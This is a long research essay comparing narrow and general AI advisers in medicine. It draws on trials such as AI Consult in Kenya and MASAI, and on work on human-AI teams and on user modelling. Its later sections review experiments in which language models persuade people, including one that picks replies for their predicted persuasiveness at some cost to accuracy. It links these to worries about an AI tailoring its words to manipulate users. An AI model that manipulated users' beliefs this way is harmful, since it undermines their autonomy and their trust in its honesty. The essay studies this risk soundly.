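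In those hospitals, nurses working remotely reviewed the scores first, so doctors on the wards did not have to deal with every false alarm. Epic's original model also looks better with a different workflow. A randomised study found that patients got antibiotics sooner when MetroHealth sent the model's warnings to pharmacists as well as doctors. Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit seems to depend as much on who receives an alert and what they do about it as on how well the model ranks patients. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) similarly credits much of TREWS's success to the early involvement of clinicians, but acknowledges that the two systems also differ in their data and settings.

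### Which failures came from narrowness?

The variation between hospitals is partly due to thresholds. A threshold of 14 in Michigan caught the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Local testing can prevent this without the program having to model why the hospitals differ.

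Narrowness more directly affects what happens in a patient's first hour. Version 2 gives no reliable score in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before this result was available, and Wong and colleagues had to leave them out of the accuracy figures. A nurse can see on arrival that a patient is shivering and confused, and a relative may mention last week's chemotherapy. A general system could ask about such things, but a program that reads only certain fields in the record depends on someone filling them in.

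The same limit may show up in patients with complicated illnesses. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Version 2 was weaker at the two large referral hospitals, Michigan and Oregon, than at the other systems. In such patients, a fast pulse or an abnormal blood count can have many causes, and the explanation may be in a doctor's notes. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* mentions a team that uses language models to search those notes for signs of sepsis. This could help, since language models predict well from free text, but TREWS already allows for some confusing illnesses without a general model.

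A sepsis score also doesn't help doctors decide what to do next. A patient with both sepsis and heart failure may need fluids for the sepsis but be harmed by them because of the heart failure. The doctor has to weigh these risks, and a more accurate score would not determine how much fluid to give.

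## Randomised trials of narrow and general clinical tools

The main TREWS study had no group of patients without alerts. A randomised trial creates such a group by assigning the tool at random, so both groups have similar proportions of easy and difficult cases. If one group does better by more than luck would explain, the cause is the tool and what people did because of it. Benchmarks can't show whether a tool improves outcomes, since even excellent advice has no effect if the doctor ignores it or would have done the same thing anyway.

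Trials of tools that advise doctors often randomise doctors or whole clinics rather than patients, because a doctor who had the tool for only some patients would apply what they learned from it to the others. This design requires more patients, since those who see the same doctor tend to have similar results. Choosing an outcome is also difficult. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that some outcomes are easier to attribute to a language model, while others, such as mortality, matter more but have many other causes.

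### The AI Consult trial in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its AI Consult tool works inside the clinics' record system. When an officer finishes a section of the notes, such as the history or the diagnosis, the system sends the notes to GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. A green mark means the model found no problem, and a yellow one means it has advice that the officer may open. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it before continuing but need not act on it. The tool cannot prescribe or order anything.

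*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reported a randomised trial of the tool at 16 clinics. A randomly chosen 52 of 103 clinical officers had the tool, and the other 51 used the same record system without it. The officers saw 9,691 participating patients between April and July 2025. Callers who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients after three and 14 days, and a panel of physicians decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering a harm such as a missed diagnosis.

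Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups of patients came from different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. An invented example shows how this can hide a benefit:

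| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

Here the tool prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined totals because most of the patients it was used for came from the clinic with sicker people.

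Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. Only 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went into hospital, too few to compare. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says detecting modest effects on such rare events might take more than 100,000 patients.

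The officers' records did improve. In the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. However, Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in the specific decisions they checked. Officers with the tool were no better at using antibiotics correctly for patients with fever, and they newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, against 5.5% without the tool. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run.

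The panel also reviewed the advice in 1,000 red alerts. It judged 91.8% of this advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision about how far to follow it was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Much of the good advice therefore had little chance to help anyone. The trial shows the effect of giving clinical officers a general model in ordinary practice, but not the effect its advice could have if they used it well.

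### An earlier study with better results

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) had already reported more encouraging results from 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. They called it a quality improvement study, but it was in effect randomised too, because Penda had randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic to receive the tool. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

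The two studies mostly agree once we separate decisions from outcomes. Korom and colleagues did not find a significant difference in outcomes either. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Alastair Denniston, who worked on the later trial, points out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without treatment, in which case a better decision makes no measurable difference.

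The earlier study found about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 50 of those errors would have caused treatment to fail, preventing all 72 would reduce failures from 20 per 1,000 to about 18.6. The later trial could reliably detect only a much larger fall, to about 10 per 1,000.

Part of the improvement may also reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The raters saw only the written record, and by the end of the study clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. If a clinician asks a child's mother about vomiting but doesn't write down the answer, a rater may count this as an error. The largest improvement was a 32% drop in history-taking errors, where writing more would help most.

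The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors were only 4% lower than in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Also in the first month, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the tool had raised several red alerts, including one advising oxygen. Alerts did not appear reliably at the time, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

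Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. Among those who could see its alerts, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while the share stayed at 45–50% among those who could not. The later trial began four days after this study ended. If some clinicians who had learned from the tool joined the trial's control group, their patients may have benefited too, which would make the tool look less useful.

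### When better notes do not mean better care

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better notes reflect better decisions. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined patients and drafted care plans. A language model commented on each plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician next examined and treated the same patient, and later assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The researchers based these comparisons on 491 visits in which they had randomised the order of the two versions.

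The health workers found the feedback helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Among tests that would have been negative, the feedback led health workers to order fewer for malaria but more for urinary infections and anaemia. It did not significantly increase the number of cases they would have found.

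One problem was that the model received only what the health worker had written. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physician's. The model's suggestions about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's choices as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of its suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that helped.

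Doctors using MYCIN knew about dehydration, so they could make up for what the program lacked. In Kano, the model lacked facts about the patient, and the health workers often lacked the training to judge its advice. Giving such users a model with broad knowledge may not be enough to produce good decisions.

### Doctors using language models on written cases

Many trials use written cases instead of patients, which makes it easier to measure whether a doctor's answer is right. In the best-known early one, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to use either their usual reference works alone or those works plus GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. The trial was small and tested a model that is now very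 old, though many people took the result as evidence that doctors could not make use of good advice.

Later trials have been more positive. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians worked on five cases that asked what to do for the patient, not only what was wrong. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. That review warns that the two trials also differed in their tasks and scoring, so the contrast does not show that language models are better at planning treatment than at diagnosis. Wu and colleagues' randomised experiment, which used a much newer model, also found a modest improvement in doctors' plans.

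*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers to the same cases with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. The model led some physicians to change correct answers to wrong ones, but nearly five times as many changes went from wrong to right. Physicians were more often right when they judged that at least one of the model's cited sources supported its answer.

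A specialised product had less effect on accuracy. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a medical language model with European certification. Doctors who used it to diagnose rheumatic diseases were faster but no more accurate.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the literature and concludes that AI helps doctors with well-defined detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. The evidence on diagnosis is weak because it rests on the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, but the evidence on detection is much stronger.

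### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial of a narrow tool is MASAI, which tested AI support for reading mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. The software, Transpara, is a convolutional neural network, a program trained to recognise patterns in images. It gives each examination a risk score and marks suspicious areas, without using any information about the woman's home, work or wishes.

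In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the AI group, two radiologists read each high-risk examination and one read each of the others. The software therefore did slightly more than advise, because its score determined whether a second radiologist read the images.

Researchers randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening. The results for interval cancers followed in January 2026. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) gives the rates, and Lund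 University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of cases.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

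With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened and did 44% fewer readings. The false-positive rate was about the same in both groups.

The trial mainly tested whether screening with AI support would miss more cancers, as measured by the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Its designers decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% would be acceptable. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Since the upper end was below 20%, the trial met this criterion, but it did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

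The table also shows that finding 76 more cancers at screening led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists would presumably have found some of the other 65 at a later screening. Others might never have caused symptoms, so finding them would have exposed women to unnecessary treatment. Such overdiagnosis would still increase the share of cancers found at screening. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the tool's effect on women's health remains uncertain.

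Trials of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, show a similar pattern. Sánchez describes two trials of software that marks possible growths on the screen. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. Neither trial measured whether fewer people later got cancer. A before-and-after study found that doctors' detection rate without such software fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. Other changes could explain the fall, but it suggests that even a very narrow tool might weaken the skills of the people who are supposed to check it.

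### What the trials show about breadth

The MASAI and AI Consult trials are too different to support the conclusion that narrow tools work and general ones don't. A mammogram contains nearly all the information Transpara needs, while GPT-4o had only what a clinical officer had typed. Clinical officers also see a wider range of problems than a radiologist looking for one disease, and may see a child with malnutrition, a man with a rash and a woman with chest pain in the same morning.

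The starting points also differed. Penda's clinics had already used a narrow tool, a set of decision trees that reminded clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that Penda introduced it alongside other efforts to improve quality, and that adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. This left less room for a general model to improve care, although clinicians still made many mistakes in cases the decision trees did not cover.

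The two trials had similar results on the outcomes closest to patients' health. Interval cancers were 12% less common with Transpara in MASAI, and the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but neither difference was statistically significant. MASAI looks more successful partly because it was designed to show that AI support was not much worse than a second radiologist, whereas the AI Consult trial needed to show a large improvement over usual care.

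The trials show that a tool can be useful without broad knowledge. Transpara helped specialists find more cancers with much less work, and a general understanding of the women's lives would probably have added nothing to that task. The trials also show that broad knowledge does not guarantee a benefit. In Kano, a general model changed more than half of the health workers' prescriptions without clearly improving them.

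The trials don't settle whether good advice on open-ended decisions needs breadth, because none that tested such decisions included a group with narrow tools. The available evidence is indirect. Penda's experience with decision trees suggests that narrow tools leave many cases uncovered, and the trials with written cases suggest that a general model can help with some of them.

### A trial that would test breadth directly

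Sending patients home from hospital would be a good subject for such a trial, because the decision is open-ended and bad results are fairly common. Researchers could randomly assign doctors on many wards to work with one of the following:

- the usual records and reference works;
- the same resources plus a set of narrow tools, such as a readmission score, a score for the risk of falls and a program that checks for drug interactions;
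- the same resources plus a general model that reads the notes and can ask about the stairs, the daughter and the pharmacy.

A fourth group could use a general model that produces only the same scores and warnings as the narrow tools. This would separate the effect of broad knowledge from that of a broad task. Doctors with any of these tools would need equally good training and equally convenient software. Otherwise, researchers might mistake the benefit of a better screen design for that of a better model.

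Before each decision, a physician from another ward would rate how open-ended it was, for example by how much it depended on facts missing from the record. If breadth matters for the reason its defenders give, the general model's advantage over the narrow tools should be larger for more open-ended decisions. An equal advantage in simple and open-ended cases would suggest another cause, such as clearer explanations. If the general model had no advantage, the doctors and their narrow tools probably had enough knowledge between them.

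The main outcome could be death or an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, so that a death at home would not count as a success. Researchers should also ask patients whether the plan met their own aims, such as getting to a wedding on Saturday. An independent doctor could examine a random sample of patients and then judge their plans, as in Kano, to check that the care had improved and not only the notes.

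The trial would have to be large. If failures were as rare as in Kenya, it would need about 110,000 patients per group to show that a general model reduced them from 2.0% to 1.8%, using the Kenyan trial's allowance for patients who share a doctor. If a fifth of patients died or came back, it would need only about 9,000 per group to show a reduction from 20% to 18%. Testing whether the advantage grows with open-endedness would take several times as many. A large hospital system could manage this, but the general model would probably be out of date before the results appeared, as GPT-4o was by the time Agweyu and colleagues published theirs.

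## Experiments on whether an adviser must model the person

An adviser that helps decide whether a patient can go home may need to know about the stairs at home and the pharmacy, and also about the patient, who might play down pain or stop taking the tablets. Knowledge of people was one of Yudkowsky's main worries about tool AI, because a program that can predict how its user will react can choose its words for their effect. If good advice doesn't require a model of the user, designers could give an adviser broad knowledge of the world and still avoid much of that danger.

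### Four degrees of user model

A system can represent its user in more or less detail:

- Nothing about the user. A risk score gives a calibrated probability, such as 0.15, which is the same whoever reads it.
- A statistical record of where people err. A network developed alongside the chess program Maia estimates whether a player is about to make a serious mistake.
- An estimate of this person's goals and values. Google's Wayfinding AI, an experimental health chatbot, comes close to this by asking people about their situation and what they want to achieve.
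- A rich model of this person's beliefs and psychology. In one experiment, Google DeepMind gave a chatbot a profile of each user's personality, life events and habits.

A more detailed model of its user gives a system more ways to help or manipulate them, so it matters how much detail good advice needs.

### Mistakes that the user can anticipate

Designers may need to think about the user even if the finished tool contains no user model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a person who can either accept a program's recommendation or work out the answer alone. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one costs β points. Working out the answer also costs λ points of effort. If the person working alone is right with probability a, they should accept a recommendation when its chance of being right is at least:

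*a − λ / (1 + β)*

Suppose a doctor earns 1 point for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. Examining a scan carefully always gives the right answer, but the effort takes away 0.5 points. The doctor should then accept any recommendation that is at least 75% likely to be right. Program A is right on 90% of scans, and its mistakes follow no pattern. Program B is right on only 85%, but all its mistakes are on images from an old scanner. These make up 30 of a batch of 100 scans, and Program B is right on only half of them.

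| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 90 | 85 |
| Scans the doctor accepts without checking | 100 | 70 |
| Scans the doctor checks | 0 | 30 |
| Correct final decisions | 90 | 100 |
| Points | 90 − 10 = 80 | 100 − 15 = 85 |

The less accurate program leads to better decisions because the doctor knows when to check it. With program A, the doctor has no reason to check one scan rather than another, and checking them all would earn only 50 points. Program B contains no information about the doctor. Its designers only had to know how accurate doctors are and how much mistakes and effort lower the score.

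Bansal and colleagues trained programs to maximise the team's expected score instead of their own accuracy. One program that predicted hospital deaths became 0.4 percentage points less accurate, but the team's expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760 per case. However, the expected score gives extra credit for confidence in correct answers, and the points the team would actually have earned fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The users were also simulated and perfectly rational, so this is weak evidence that the method would help real doctors.

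Real people often fail to notice where a program goes wrong. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people worked with a program that judged whether blood vessels in a video were stalled or flowing. Afterwards, 72% said they did not know, or were unsure, what types of errors it made. Most thought it made as many errors on stalled vessels as on flowing ones, including people whose version the researchers had tuned to favour one kind. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system that is good at one task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence that it isn't. This could be a particular problem with general models, which can answer a hard medical question well and then fail on a question about a car wash.

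People who learn a program's weaknesses can work around them. In a battle game described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), researchers made an AI player fail in specific situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this could lure the enemy elsewhere before switching the AI on. But an update can make such knowledge out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that updates should stay compatible with what users have learned to expect, because a more accurate version may fail on cases where they trusted the old one.

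In an approach called learning to defer, a program itself chooses which cases to hand over to the person, instead of relying on users to know when to check. It estimates the benefits and drawbacks of leaving each case to the person, and defers when that is better than giving its own answer. It needs a record of how often the person is right on different kinds of cases, such as images from the old scanner, but it does not need to represent the doctor's beliefs or wishes. The Swedish breast screening trial used its risk score in a similar way.

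### Do people and programs decide better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g (the difference in standard deviations) of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with a g of −0.23.

The results depended on whether people or the program were better at the task. In one set of experiments, people who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, and the program was right 73% of the time. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the program alone. With pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the program 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the program.

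Most of these experiments used older, narrower AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The results from 420 papers were similar. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. Still, broader models do not seem to have solved the problem of combining human and machine judgement.

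Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. But the result fits the idea behind learning to defer, that a system can help more by leaving certain cases to the person. A statistical record could be enough to identify those cases.

### A narrow model of human mistakes

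Chess shows how detailed such a record can be without including anything else about people. Ordinary chess engines look for the best move, but in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) wanted to predict the move a person of a given strength would play. They used the neural network design of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, but trained it on human games from the website Lichess. They sorted players into nine groups by rating, from 1100 to 1900, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each group.

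The resulting Maia networks take the position and each player's last six moves, and output the most likely next move. Strong engines also search through possible continuations, but adding even a small search to Maia made its predictions 5–10 percentage points less accurate. Presumably, players often choose a move that looks natural without calculating its consequences.

| Program | Best accuracy at predicting human moves | Rating of the players it predicted best |
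|---|---|---|
| Maia trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |
| Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, a conventional engine | 41.1% | 1900 |

Each Maia network best predicted the moves of players near the skill level it was trained on. In contrast, every version of Stockfish weakened by limiting how far ahead it searched predicted strong players' moves better than weak players'. A program that loses as often as a beginner therefore doesn't necessarily make the mistakes a beginner would.

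McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained a network to predict blunders, defined as moves that reduce a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. It was trained on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves, and it outperformed the simpler methods they tested. A later system, *Maia-2* (2024), covers all skill levels with one network. The earlier networks, one for each skill level, sometimes predicted that players at one level would handle a position correctly, slightly better players would blunder, and still better players would get it right.

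Maia can do all this without information about why people make mistakes. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind a move. The model also has no information about players' lives outside chess.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) used Maia to build strong partners for weak players. In one of its games, "hand and brain", the stronger partner names a type of piece and the weaker one chooses a move with it. Suppose the best move is a knight move that gives a 70% chance of winning, but the weak partner would find it only a quarter of the time and would otherwise play a knight move that gives a 30% chance. Naming the knight then gives a 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40% chance of winning. If every rook move gives a 50% chance, the strong partner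 should name the rook. A doctor reasons the same way when prescribing a slightly weaker drug because McCarthy's patient would refuse the stronger one for its taste.

In another game, a coin toss before each move decided whether the strong or the weak partner would play it. The best new partner considered how each player was likely to respond over the next two turns. Its team won 66.5% of the points against a team of Leela and an identical weak player. This partner scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess, so its advantage came from suiting the other players, not from being stronger. The weak players were all copies of Maia, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with people.

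The same information also made the new partner better at exploiting weakness. The weak player on its own team lost an average of 3.37 percentage points of winning chance per move, while the identical player on Leela's team lost 4.21, because the new partner steered the game towards positions that the opposing weak player would handle badly. So even a narrow model of human error can harm people as well as help them, though only within the activity it models, which here is chess.

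### The public and medical chatbots

Unlike chess partners, who can both see the whole position, a health chatbot depends on what people type. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a randomised study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios, some of them using one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The models identified the relevant condition 94.9% of the time when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models identified it less than 34.5% of the time, no better than a control group without AI.

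*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical benchmarks miss this problem because they use cases that someone has already described clearly. A patient must decide alone which symptoms to mention, then work out what the answer means and which suggestions to accept. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* says poor descriptions of symptoms were not the only cause of the failure, so collecting better information may solve only part of the problem. All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

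A chatbot with a detailed model of the user might guess what they had left out, but it could also ask. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested the second approach in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, using a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash called Wayfinding AI that they had trained to ask for relevant details. Wayfinding AI's first reply contained a specific clarifying question in 87.7% of conversations, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary model. For instance, it asked someone with a puzzling test result about recent infections, surgery or injuries.

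In the main experiment, 130 people discussed their own health questions with both chatbots. They found the Wayfinding AI more helpful and better at understanding their goals, but had no clear preference about which chatbot to use next time. Sayres and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct or led to better decisions.

How a chatbot asks questions also matters. In an earlier test, only one of ten people directly answered its questions, partly because they were hard to spot in long replies. One participant thought they were rhetorical. The final version put the questions in the conversation and the current best answer in a separate column, and people answered much more often. This change required no knowledge of any individual user.

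Choosing good questions seems to require broad ability. *PSEBench* (2026) tested whether models could assess reports of patient safety incidents and notice missing information. Three medical models ranked near the bottom and were especially weak at handling missing information. Frontier general models were the most accurate overall, though they handled incomplete reports inconsistently. The medical models were much smaller than the best general ones, but the result fits the view that a health adviser should know a lot about illness and daily life so that it can ask about them, even if it starts with no information about the user.

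The user's answers form a small user model for the length of the conversation. If a patient says they live alone and want to attend a wedding on Saturday, the system can take both into account. Unlike a profile built over years, this model contains mainly what the patient chose to reveal for the present decision, and the system can delete it afterwards.

### What a detailed profile adds

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment on whether much richer information about a person improves the advice they receive. The 992 participants first completed a long survey about their personality, life events and habits. They then discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received a summary of the participant's survey answers in one group, summaries of their earlier conversations in another, and neither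 in a control group.

People clearly noticed the personalisation, but it made no measurable difference to how useful or competent they found the chatbot, or how close to it they felt. All three ratings rose over the five days in every group. After the first conversation, people with personalised chatbots said they were less likely to follow the advice, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The chatbot with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on at that point, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off.

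Akbulut and colleagues also looked for signs of undue trust. After five days, people with personalised chatbots accepted impossible suggestions no more often than the control group. Those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations accepted plausible suggestions somewhat more often, but this result was exploratory and could be due to chance. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's relationships improved, so a detailed profile could still lead to better advice in ways users didn't notice within five days.

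### Does personal information make a system more persuasive?

The main danger of a detailed user model is that someone could use it to change people's minds for their own purposes. Some early experiments suggested that this works well. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found, in studies with 1,788 people, that messages ChatGPT had matched to readers' psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones.

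In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held short debates with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents had demographic information about the participant. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher than in debates between people.

That figure combines the effect of the personal information with GPT-4's general skill at debating. An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), found that even without the information, the odds were 21.3% higher with GPT-4 than with a human opponent, though this difference could easily be chance. The effect of the information alone is the difference between GPT-4 with it and GPT-4 without it. The 2025 article reported that this difference was statistically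 significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a mistake in the calculation. By the corrected estimate, the information raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. If GPT-4 without the information increased agreement in half of its debates, this would mean about 60% with it, with a plausible range of 49% to 69%.

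*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more precise estimate of the effect of personalisation, from experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The researchers personalised some conversations by giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and others by training models on conversations that came with personal details. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the average shift from 8.34 to 10.60 points.

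The two results are compatible, since Salvi and colleagues' estimate is uncertain enough to include a small effect. Their headline figure is large mainly because it compares GPT-4 with people. Matz and colleagues may have found a positive effect partly because their measures included how persuasive people thought a message was. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that people's opinion of a persuader does not always match how far their attitudes move. Personal details may also work better when combined with other methods. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a model that relied on personalisation alone was less persuasive in debates than a fixed written argument, but one that combined personalisation with statistics was the most persuasive.

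These experiments test the value of giving a model information about a person beforehand. A model without a stored profile can still learn about someone during a conversation and respond to their objections, so deleting profiles would not remove that ability. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model, although some of the difference may be due to the conversation containing more text.

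The result most relevant to Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on a personal profile. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added an average of 2.32 points for two open models, five times the average effect of personalisation. The smaller of the two became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The method selected replies for their effect, as Yudkowsky had feared, but it relied on patterns in how people generally react. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

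The best way to persuade people may change as models change. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that instructions to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT less persuasive. None of these persuasion experiments tested an adviser that had known someone for months and had their trust. Personal information could matter more in that setting than in a single political conversation.

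### Which kinds of advice need a user model?

Advice doesn't need to account for the user's values or beliefs if the user has already decided what they want and can apply the answer correctly. For example, doctors who want the probability of sepsis need the same number regardless of their personalities. A record of common mistakes can still help designers decide when the tool should show a warning or hand over a case.

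Values matter when sensible people would choose differently given the same facts. A patient's dislike of side effects can change the treatment threshold, and an adviser can't tell how strong that dislike is from medical knowledge alone. The adviser can usually ask, and a few answers may be enough. If the patient is unconscious, the adviser has to rely on the family or an earlier statement of the patient's wishes.

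A person's beliefs matter when they have to understand the advice and carry it out. Someone who thinks antibiotics are only for fever may stop taking them once the fever goes. An adviser could discover this without a psychological profile by asking the patient to explain the plan in their own words. Teaching also depends on what the learner misunderstands, but Maia suggests that a record of common mistakes could provide part of that information.

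Asking works less well if the patient hides how much they drink or insists that the pain is mild. The adviser then has to infer what the patient won't say, and a detailed model of that patient might help. A daughter or family doctor may know the patient well enough to notice. A detailed user model might therefore be most valuable when a patient consults a chatbot alone, but then nobody else is present to notice manipulation.

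## Which parts of generality carry the danger

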